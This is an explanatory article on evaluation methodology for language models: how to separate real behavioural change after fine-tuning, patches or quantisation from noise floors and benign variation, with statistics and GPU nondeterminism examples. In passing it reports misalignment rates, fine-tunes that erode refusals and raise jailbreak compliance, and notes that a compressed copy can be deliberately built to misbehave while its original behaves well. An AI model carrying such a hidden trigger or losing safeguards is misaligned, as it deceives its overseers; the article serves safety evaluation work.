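# Judging whether a model's behaviour has changed by comparison with harmless variation

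## Why an unchanged model gives different results, and what evaluators must decide

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same question differently even when nobody has altered it. Developers also often alter their models by training them further, correcting faults or moving them to cheaper hardware. To tell whether an alteration changed a model's behaviour, evaluators must separate its effect from differences that would have appeared anyway. One way is to measure those differences by comparing the model with itself or with versions known to be harmless, then check whether the suspected change is larger. The methods come from statistics, research on evaluating models and reproducing results, and software testing.

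Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives a typical example. Researchers train a model further on a narrow subject and report that its misalignment rate, the share of replies that are harmful, deceptive or otherwise contrary to its developers' intentions, more than doubled, from 0.4% to 0.9%. But nobody ran the original model twice to see how much its rate varies between runs. If two runs commonly differ by half a point, the study hasn't shown that the model changed. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of telling 0.4% from 0.9%.

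### Models, answers and tests

A model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers called weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it produces a model called a fine-tune. A patch is a small correction aimed at one fault. Quantisation means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16, so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The reference model is the version the evaluator starts from, and the change under test is the fine-tune, patch, checkpoint or serving change being evaluated.

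Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next (the next-token probabilities), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the software in effect squares these and rescales them, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The sampling seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers.

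In theory, greedy decoding or a fixed seed should make a model repeat itself exactly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that services give varying answers even at temperature 0 because the rounding in the arithmetic depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so makes the model run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this in SGLang, a program for running models, and uses a seed for each request so that answers also repeat above temperature 0. This helps with rerunning one model but much less with comparing two, because, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring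 all the noises of LLM Evals*, a fixed seed or a low temperature suppresses the variation only while the model stays exactly the same.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items. A program can check some answers against a key. For the others, evaluators often use a judge, a second language model that labels or rates the first model's answers.

Measurements of what is nominally the same model can therefore differ for several reasons:

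- numerics, meaning rounding differences that depend on hardware, software and server load;
- sampling, the random draw of tokens;
- the test environment, above all for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, reset its limits on time, processor and memory for version 4.0 and so reduced timeouts and errors. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding benchmark because of infrastructure trouble;
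- the judge, which may label the same reply differently on a second reading (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists this among the weaknesses of model-based grading);
- the choice of items, since another equally good set of questions would have produced another score;
- training randomness, because two fine-tunes on the same data come out differently when training starts from different seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of fine-tuning, used one training seed per configuration, so its published intervals leave this source out.

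### Some elementary statistics

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless measurement would give. For a score *p* on *n* independent items marked right or wrong, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Wang calculates that a score of 50% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 42% to 58%. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

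The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally good. Suppose the study with the rates of 0.4% and 0.9% had collected 1,000 independent replies from each version, 4 of them misaligned before the fine-tune and 9 after. If both versions were equally prone to misalignment, the 13 misaligned replies would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.27, so even a doubled rate is weak evidence of a change here. Many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, but that threshold is only a convention.

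All of this arithmetic assumes that the observations are independent. Asking eight questions 500 times each yields 4,000 replies but, as Kaplan stresses, only eight independent items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

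A paired comparison compares two versions' results on each item instead of comparing their averages. Wang gives the example of one student who scores 50% on this year's exam and another who scores 60% on last year's. The second student may have had easier questions, so the ten-point gap would be stronger evidence of a real difference if both had taken the same exam. According to Wang, two typical models tested on 164 items must differ by 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. If the evaluator also averages many answers to each item, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

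Averaging works because the variance of a score (the square of its spread) has two parts. Wang calls them prediction noise, which comes from the model's different answers to one question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More answers per question shrink only the prediction noise. Setting the temperature to 0 removes prediction noise entirely, but Miller advises against it and gives an example in which data noise rises to replace it. Suppose the model's chance of being right on true-or-false items is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer's score is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from the random draw and 1/12 from differences between items. Averaging can remove the 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always succeeds on items where its chance was above one half and always fails on those where it was below. The variance is still 1/4, but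 all of it now comes from differences between items, so averaging more answers cannot reduce it. Using temperature 0 also means testing the model at a setting that its users may never see.

Whether to include data noise in the calculation depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A team that has to keep 200 particular customer queries working can treat those queries as the whole population and leave data noise out. A claim that a fine-tune is "no more deceptive" covers far more than the items in the test, so its margin of error has to include the variation that comes from how those items were selected.

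### Identical, different, or different enough to matter

Evaluators often confuse three questions: whether two versions are identical, whether they differ by more than harmless variation, and whether they differ enough to matter. Harmless or benign variation here means differences from causes the evaluator has accepted in advance, such as a rerun, a different sampling seed or a different type of graphics processor.

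A model's answers can change without a measurable loss of accuracy. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 25,000 benchmark items, then ran the identical command again. The score flipped on 1.31% of the items, meaning that one run got the item right and the other got it wrong, while accuracy moved by 0.02 percentage points. A model can therefore fail a test of identical output against itself. An 8-bit copy of the same model flipped 8.71% of the items, more than six times as many as the rerun, yet scored 42.48% against the original's 42.43%. The copy was plainly not identical to the original, but its gains and losses cancelled out, so it lost no measurable accuracy.

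Kübler and colleagues left the weights of the larger Llama 3.3 70B unchanged but switched its attention calculations, and the working memory they use, to 8 bits. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points. Pooling all the items gave a p-value of 0.025, while another way of combining the benchmarks gave 0.076, so the evidence for a real loss is fair but not overwhelming. Even if the loss is real, an operator may accept it to save memory on every request, and the researchers note that a copy with some loss can still be useful.

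Kaplan's case presents the opposite problem. A rise from 0.4% to 0.9% means 5,000 more misaligned replies per million, which could matter a great deal, but a test of ordinary size would miss it more often than not. A result of "no significant difference" therefore provides almost no reassurance. To claim that a change is small enough, the evaluator has to state beforehand the largest acceptable difference (the equivalence margin) and show that the true difference is below it.

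One flip on one item is also poor evidence that the model's behaviour on that item has changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 exam questions, collecting ten answers per question from each at temperature 0.7. With one greedy run per version, 329 items flipped, but on 83 of them, a quarter, the ten answers showed no change beyond measurement error. The greedy runs also missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed, because the chance of a correct answer had moved without flipping the greedy answer between right and wrong.

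### Noise floor and benign range

The noise floor is the spread of measured differences when an evaluator compares the same model with itself. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in images, measured it before making any other comparison. Three repeats of every model under every condition gave a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points, so two single runs must differ by about 1.93 points before the difference can be distinguished from noise. The spread was thirteen times as large for the noisiest combination of model and condition as for the quietest, so a floor measured on one model can't be relied on for another. A floor also covers only the sources of variation that the evaluator allowed. The repeats in *DecoyCount* captured variation from sampling but not from differences in implementation, and a floor measured on one server can be too low for a comparison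 across two.

The benign range is the spread of measured differences across several versions of a model that actually differ, but in ways the evaluator accepts as harmless, such as 8-bit or retrained copies. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benign range for each model they studied. They fine-tuned the model on six sets of factual questions and answers, on subjects from astronomy to music theory, and recorded how far each fine-tune moved the rate of a given fault, such as flattery or deception. They counted a fine-tune on suspect data as harmful only if the rise in the fault was statistically significant and exceeded the average shift of the six harmless fine-tunes by a set multiple of the standard deviation of those six shifts. They needed the second condition because, with 200 questions and 20 answers to each, even a shift too small to matter could be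 statistically significant.

An evaluator can push the noise floor down towards zero by asking more questions and asking each one more often. The benign range will not shrink to zero, because its versions have different weights and do behave differently, and better measurement only shows those differences more clearly. A change can therefore be far above the noise floor but well inside the benign range, as any competent fine-tune on astronomy questions might be. An evaluator who uses the noise floor when the benign range is the right comparison will flag nearly every update once the test is sensitive enough.

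Exceeding the benign range also does not prove that a change matters. Some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested were so stable under harmless fine-tuning that their range was close to zero, and 15% of the shifts that passed both tests were smaller than one percentage point. The range can also be too wide. When Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only correct medical advice, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, though the test set had only 35 requests and the analysis was not planned in advance. An evaluator who had counted fine-tuning on correct advice as harmless would have placed that loss of refusals inside the benign range.

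## Choosing which variation to treat as harmless

A change can stand out against one kind of harmless variation but not another. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) put 2,400 multiple-choice questions to a model twice, switching kernels (routines that each do one part of a model's arithmetic on the graphics processor) between runs. Ten answers changed. Restarting the server changed no answers with the full-precision model, 5 with an 8-bit copy and 20 with a 4-bit copy. The kernel switch stands out against the first kind of restart but not the other two, so someone has to decide which restart is the right comparison, preferably before seeing the ten changed answers.

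### From a rerun to a new fine-tune

The evaluator compares the change under test with a harmless variation of their choice. The table lists nine candidates, roughly in order of how much each allows to vary. A serving engine is the program that runs a model and handles requests, and a batch is a group of requests that the engine computes together.

| Yardstick | What stays fixed | What varies | What a larger change would show |
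|---|---|---|---|
| Second sample, same seed | Weights, prompts, settings, server | Rounding, through server load | Something beyond this server's rounding has changed |
| Another sampling seed | Weights, prompts, settings, server | The random draw of tokens as well | The probabilities of the answers have moved |
| Another batch size or GPU | Weights, prompts, engine | The order and rounding of the arithmetic | The effect is larger than ordinary hardware differences |
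| Another serving engine | Weights, prompts | All the software that runs the model | The effect is larger than the gap between two implementations |
| 8-bit copy | Original training, prompts | Slight rounding of the weights | The effect is larger than that of light compression |
| 4-bit copy | Original training, prompts | Coarse rounding of the weights | The effect is larger than that of heavy compression |
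| Reworded prompt | Weights, server, meaning of the prompt | The wording | The model is responding to more than a change of words |
| Retrained copy | Training data and settings | Random starting values, order of the data | The effect is larger than the luck of one training run |
| Fine-tune on harmless data | Starting model, amount of training | The content of the training data | The content matters, beyond the effect of fine-tuning as such |

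The first four variations measure a noise floor, and several compressed, retrained or fine-tuned copies together give a benign range. The reworded prompt is unusual in this list because it changes the question and leaves the model untouched. Its place in the order depends on how much the evaluator rewords it.

Allowing more to vary usually produces larger differences, but not always, so the order in the table can't replace measurement. On the 8B model that Kübler and colleagues tested, the share of flipped items was 1.3% for a rerun, between 2.4% and 2.8% for other hardware and another engine, and 12.6% for a 4-bit copy. But in Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, restarting a 4-bit server changed 20 answers, and moving from full precision to one 8-bit format changed 21.

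### Four grounds for calling a variation harmless

The best-justified choice is the variation between two samples drawn from one model under the same conditions, because the expected difference between their scores is provably zero. This follows from the samples having the same probability distribution. It holds even for a biased judge, because the bias affects both samples equally. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) drew two samples for each of 220 prompts and had a judge rate them on a seven-point scale. The mean difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

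Kaplan's second yardstick, speculative decoding, also rests on a theorem, which guarantees that output tokens have exactly the full model's probabilities. A small, fast draft model proposes tokens and the full model checks them. If the draft model gives a token probability *q* and the full model gives it *p*, the software accepts the proposal with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*), so it can only draw tokens that the full model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. Suppose the full model gives token A 60% and token B 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The software accepts three-quarters of the proposals of A, so A appears 60% of the time. It accepts every proposal of B, which accounts for 20% of the output, and replaces every rejected A with B, which accounts for another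 20%. B therefore appears 40% of the time.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and correct code. Checking several tokens in one pass produces different rounding errors from generating them one at a time, so the software rejected 0.7% of proposals even when the full model acted as its own draft model. On Llama 3.1 8B, speculative decoding scored 0.14 points below ordinary decoding, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. Kaplan traced the deficit to hard multi-step problems but could not find the cause. The same check had revealed two bugs during development. When a comparison that should in theory show no difference shows one, the evaluator should first suspect the procedure or the software.

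The theorem also requires both samples to be drawn under the same conditions. In the study of drift, Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between instances of the server. Two samples from different instances therefore don't come from the same distribution, and the theorem does not cover them.

Changes of GPU or engine fall under the second ground, construction, because the same weights should compute the same function apart from rounding. This is usually a safe assumption. Kübler and colleagues found no evidence of lost accuracy when they moved their 8B model to another type of GPU, to a single GPU or to another engine. But the assumption depends on the software working correctly. A 4-bit copy of the 70B model scored 17.70% against the original's 57.15% in one engine, while a spot check of the same copy in a second engine showed a much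 smaller loss. The researchers suspect a bug in the first engine. Anyone who had assumed the two engines were interchangeable would have counted the larger loss as harmless variation.

Software can also change without notice. The library in which Blagojevich and Sunderland switched kernels normally chooses among three, depending on which other packages are installed. The version they used did not report which one it chose. An evaluator who relies on a variation being harmless by construction should record which kernel actually ran and confirm that accuracy is roughly as expected.

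The third ground is measurement, where an evaluator tests a copy and finds it equivalent to the original. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) distinguish two standards in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. A compressed copy is task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within the original's own variation between sampled runs. It is distribution-lossless if its next-token probabilities are practically the same as the original's. To check the second standard, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each candidate token, add these up, and average the sums over many positions in a text. If the original gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10% and the copy gives them 65%, 27% and 8%, the sum is 60 + 27 + 8 = 95%. They require an average of at least 99%. Some copies met the task standard with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, but the stricter standard required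 5 to 6 bits.

A variation that leaves one behaviour unchanged may still change another. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made a version of Llama-3.2-3B whose weights had half the rounding error of a 4-bit copy. It gave the original model's replies almost the same probability as the original did, but it complied with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, 5.8 percentage points less often. Someone can also deliberately build a compressed copy that misbehaves while the full-precision original behaves well, so it is unsafe to use copies of unknown origin as examples of harmless variation.

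An evaluator's own judgement is the weakest ground for treating a variation as harmless. Someone who reads a set of training data and finds nothing objectionable has learned rather little about how the resulting model will behave. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports training five models, differing only by seed, for each combination of starting model and dataset. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination, including those that used Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Kaplan's fine-tunes on correct medical advice also reduced refusals, both in Llama and in Qwen3.5-9B, whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

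### The matching rule

The harmless variation should match the change being tested in everything except the part whose effect is in question. A placebo does this by keeping the pill, the doctor and the patient's expectations the same as in the real treatment and leaving out only the drug.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how a conclusion can depend on which variation is treated as harmless. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Swapping the gender always changed the wording too, which could account for nearly all of the effect. Comparing the gender swap with no change at all could therefore mistake sensitivity to wording for sensitivity to gender.

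In their main method, Yang and colleagues also match the amount of text altered, because they expect larger edits to change answers more. When they couldn't match it exactly, they chose a smaller harmless edit so that the baseline for comparison would not be too high. They then re-examined a published claim that patients' gender and writing style affect models' medical decisions, and found that only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

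When two things vary at once, subtracting the effect of one does not reliably give the effect of the other. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, an 8-bit copy gave 51 answers that differed from those of the full-precision model in the same engine, but only 47 that differed from those of the full-precision model in another engine. The second comparison included an extra change but found fewer differences because the effects cancelled on some questions.

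A developer who fine-tunes a model for safety and wants to know what the safety examples did can compare it with a second fine-tune of the same model, using the same settings and number of examples but neutral content. Kaplan used this design to study harmful content, fine-tuning Qwen on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers and, separately, on the same questions with subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, the unmodified model refused 87% of harmful requests, the correct-advice fine-tune 79% and the harmful-advice fine-tune 62%. (The first drop, from 87% to 79%, was within the noise of a 35-question test.) In the matched comparison, the harmful content accounts for about 16 points of the loss, but users of the final model would experience the full 25-point drop. The matched fine-tune helps to explain a change, but a developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to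 compare it with the unmodified one.

The rule is harder to apply to a kernel patch. A restart of the unpatched server seems the nearest yardstick, but it is too narrow if it reproduces every answer exactly, because any patch that adds numbers in a different order will then exceed it. Different rounding is expected here, and the question is whether the new routine contains a mistake. A better yardstick keeps the trusted kernel and reorders the arithmetic in another way, for instance by changing the batch size. In the model from the opening example, going from batches of one to batches of eight changed 8 answers, and the kernel switch changed 10. In a larger model from the same family, the figures were 15 and 14. These comparisons don't suggest a faulty kernel. An 8-bit copy would be too broad a yardstick, since it changed at least 21 answers in the smaller model, and a patch that spoiled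 a dozen would have passed. The direction of the flips also helps, because a faulty kernel should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Kübler and colleagues recommend their test for that imbalance to engineers who are adding a new kernel.

With a later checkpoint from the same training run, the evaluator usually wants to know whether the model has changed more than it normally does between two saves. A natural comparison is with other pairs of checkpoints the same number of training steps apart. *Signal and Noise* (2025) gives some support for using a run's last few checkpoints. The spread of their scores correlated closely with the spread between models trained from different random starting values (R² = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and between models trained on the same data in a different order (R² = 0.86). These checkpoints already exist, so using them avoids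 the expense of retraining. But a close correlation doesn't make the spreads equal, and the evidence comes from benchmarks of ability, so it may not apply to refusals.

The match no longer holds if the developer introduced new data or a new method between the two checkpoints. A retrained copy is then more useful. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes this kind of control for comparing training recipes, which changed only the seed and kept the data, settings and number of steps the same. The resulting variation was roughly twice the sampling error usually quoted for a test of that size, so the usual error bar would have been too small to judge by.

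### Objections to the method

The procedure can look circular, because a change passes if it resembles a version that somebody has already declared acceptable. It largely is circular when that decision rests on judgement. Yang and colleagues define a benign edit as one that they would not expect to affect the output, yet such edits changed about one answer in seven.

The charge has less force against the other grounds. Two samples from one distribution are equivalent whether or not anyone approves them, and an evaluator can check claims based on construction or measurement. Some conclusions also hold even if the variation turns out not to be harmless. Kaplan's correct-advice fine-tunes of Llama weakened refusals and so were not harmless, but a comparison with them can still show what harmful advice added. But a change can't then be called acceptable just because it is no larger than the yardstick.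 To justify that inference, the evaluator should first compare the yardstick with the unmodified model on the behaviours that matter. The evaluator still has to trust that the yardstick is harmless on behaviours nobody tests.

Institutions also have to make such judgements. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they need not do so for a model that meets set criteria for being "similarly safe or safer". Written criteria let outsiders dispute the choice. But if each new version were compared only with the last approved one, small losses in safety could be approved one at a time and add up. Including the original model in every comparison guards against this, and Kaplan's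 drift study included the unmodified model in every session.

A second worry is that a broad yardstick can hide real harm, as the lost refusals show. Matching removes some of the unnecessary breadth, and analysing the direction of changes can reveal effects that a count of changed answers would miss. Yang and colleagues, for example, used rewording as the yardstick when they tested how models infer people's occupations from short biographies, and they found clear gender bias in a consistent direction even though the effects were small. An evaluator should also set a fixed limit on acceptable change that applies whatever the yardstick. If a ten-point fall in refusals is unacceptable, it remains unacceptable when ordinary fine-tunes cause falls of 19 points.

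An evaluator who chooses the yardstick after seeing the result can make the same result look large or small. Blagojevich and Sunderland's 8-bit copy changed 51 answers, which is ten times as many as a restart of its own server changed (5) but only two and a half times as many as a restart of the 4-bit server changed (20). Writing down the yardstick beforehand and reporting any others alongside it guards against this. In the study of inference optimisations, Kaplan fixed the predictions and the equivalence margin before the models generated any text. In the later study of drift, Kaplan computed the margins after the experiments and acknowledged this as a limitation. Making a prediction in advance helps little if it is loosely worded. Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted that the kernel switch would change some answers, but no more than server restarts do. Restarts changed anywhere from 0 to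 20 answers, so almost any small number would have confirmed the prediction.

The hardest case is a supposedly harmless cause that pushes scores in one direction instead of scattering them. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 points less often than the original. To test whether any error of that size would have the same effect, Kaya made six versions with random errors as large as the real rounding errors. Their shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points and averaged −1.1, with an interval that included zero. The drop therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding in that copy. Asking more questions would not average it away, and a single random version could have shifted in either direction.

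Evaluators should therefore record whether each harmless shift raises or lowers the score, and look at the average shift as well as the spread. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that, in its most variable case, five fine-tunes of a small Llama model on the Dolly data had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. Someone who noted only the spread of 0.09 would consider a sixth fine-tune at 0.80 normal and miss that all six were more harmful than the original model.

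## Measuring variation from hardware, batch size and numerical precision

The rounding that makes a model's answers depend on server load also makes them depend on the type and number of GPUs. Its effect on a test score can range from zero to several percentage points, so an evaluator has to measure it on the specific model and test.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most models run on 16-bit numbers, usually in a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078, and anything in between rounds to whichever is nearer. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is past the halfway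 point and rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0027 to 1 first gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0016 then gives 1.0016, which also rounds down to 1.

A model adds up thousands of terms at a time, and the order of addition depends on the batch size. With many requests in a batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums alone. With few requests, some cores would stand idle, so the software often splits each sum across several cores and adds the subtotals. The order also depends on the hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that software libraries select different kernels for different GPUs, and that the matrix units in successive NVIDIA generations round their intermediate results differently.

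The rounding slightly shifts the logits, the raw scores that the software turns into next-token probabilities. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more likely. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore picked "have" in the second run, and the model continued from a different word.

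Such flips are rare for any single token. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%, and every change occurred where the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. But the chance of at least one flip grows with the length of the answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in *L* tokens is 1 − 0.999^*L*, which is 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. Cooper and colleagues estimated flip rates from the measured gaps and shifts and put them into the same formula. They typically predicted that about one and a half times as many answers would diverge as actually did, which is close for such a simple formula.

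Once two texts differ in one token, they seldom match again. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers generated alone with answers generated under normal load. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs shared almost no further text after it.

### Why server load matters more than concurrency

The same request to a language model can give different results because other people's requests change the batch size, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a common explanation, that concurrent GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of the sums, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time. The calculation that produces a token rarely uses any operation whose result depends on which core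 finishes first, so a server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches will give the same outputs.

Later experiments support this account. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding in accelerated decoding, found that an exact rerun changed none of 60 outputs, while running the prompts in batches of four changed 69% of outputs within 128 tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found no flips when they repeated a run exactly.

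In an experiment published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each sum in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with a first version of these kernels and 42 with an improved one.

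### How far scores move

A change in wording does not always change a score. Yuan and colleagues tested how often it does by running four models in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They used greedy decoding on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, in BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format that rounds more finely than BF16) and 32-bit FP32. The table gives their results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

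| Model | Spread of accuracy, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Spread of answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 | about 9,200 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 6.0 | 0 | about 9,300 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | about 210 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 | 0 | about 120 tokens |

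The spreads are standard deviations across the 12 configurations, so the gap between the best and worst run must have been larger than the paper's headline figure of "up to 9% variation". That figure comes from the highest of the 20 BF16 results (four models on five benchmarks), a spread of 9.2 points on AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Eighteen of the 20 were below 2.4 points, and the median was about 1.5. The same reasoning model varied by only 1.0 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems, although nearly all of its answers there diverged somewhere.

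Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, varied more for two reasons. They write far more tokens (the limit was 32,768, against 2,048 for the other models), and Yuan and colleagues found that their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. Larger numerical errors look unlikely to be a third reason. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, one of them a reasoning model, on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, with 50 runs per setting. The probabilities varied by similar amounts in every model and on every chip.

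Variation was largest for tokens with a probability between about 0.1 and 0.9, and very small near 0 or 1, because of how software turns logits into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a shift of 0.1 in the difference between their logits moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in how stable their text is because of how often their leading tokens have similar probabilities and how long their answers are. They tested only single GPUs, so the finding may not extend to models spread over several.

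The type of task matters for the same reason. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that up to 9.3% of items flipped between runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked answers, but at most 1% on short classification tasks.

Finer rounding makes flips rarer. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested their small model in three formats, 320 of 32,640 top tokens flipped in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest rounding step is eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and BF16 produced about seven times as many flips. Cooper and colleagues found the same proportionality in larger models, where reducing the noise tenfold removes about nine-tenths of the flips and only exact agreement removes them all.

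### Measuring the noise floor

The floor should cover every environment in which the two versions might run. If both will run on one server, varying the load is enough. If the reference model's scores come from other machines, the evaluator should include the GPU types and counts of those machines, and the 12 configurations that Yuan and colleagues used are a reasonable template. The evaluator should keep the number format fixed unless it is part of the change under test. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) found that switching between BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

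Before varying anything, the evaluator should repeat one run exactly, with the same machine, batches and order of requests. The outputs should match token for token. If they don't, something uncontrolled is changing, and it may be unrelated to hardware. Cooper and colleagues traced one such difference to Llama 3.2's prompt template, which inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date change alone made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs.

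The evaluator can then vary the configuration, using the real test prompts and full-length answers, because a quick check on a convenient text can miss an effect. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching altered the gap between the top two logits at about 55% of positions in texts of 256 tokens, but at none in texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, it had no effect in batches of 32 but altered the gap at more than half the positions in batches of 8 or 16. Batching changed the order in which the kernels added numbers at some text lengths and batch sizes but not at others.

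It isn't safe to test only the largest batch as the worst case either. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found less, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no trend. The three groups measured somewhat different things, so the results may not conflict, but they provide no general rule. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, identify three other conditions that can change the logits:

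- whether the server reads a prompt in one piece or in several;
- whether it processes a stretch of text all at once or one token at a time;
- whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request with the same opening.

Fu and colleagues give a formula for how many runs are needed. A standard deviation estimated from *N* independent runs has a standard error of about 1/√(2(*N* − 1)) of its own value. That is 50% for 3 runs, 21% for 12 and 10% for 50. By this formula, the 9.2 points in the table are uncertain by about 2 points. But runs that use the same order of addition aren't independent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics with batches of 16, 32 and 64, so those three runs provide no more information than one. It is worth checking how many of the runs produced different outputs.

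For each run, the evaluator should keep:

- the score on every item, so that flips can be counted as well as averages;
- the full answers, their lengths and the position at which each pair first diverges;
- the probabilities of the top few tokens up to that position (beyond it the runs are continuing different texts, so the probabilities are no longer comparable);
- the exact prompt tokens, GPU type and count, engine version, number format, batch size and kernels.

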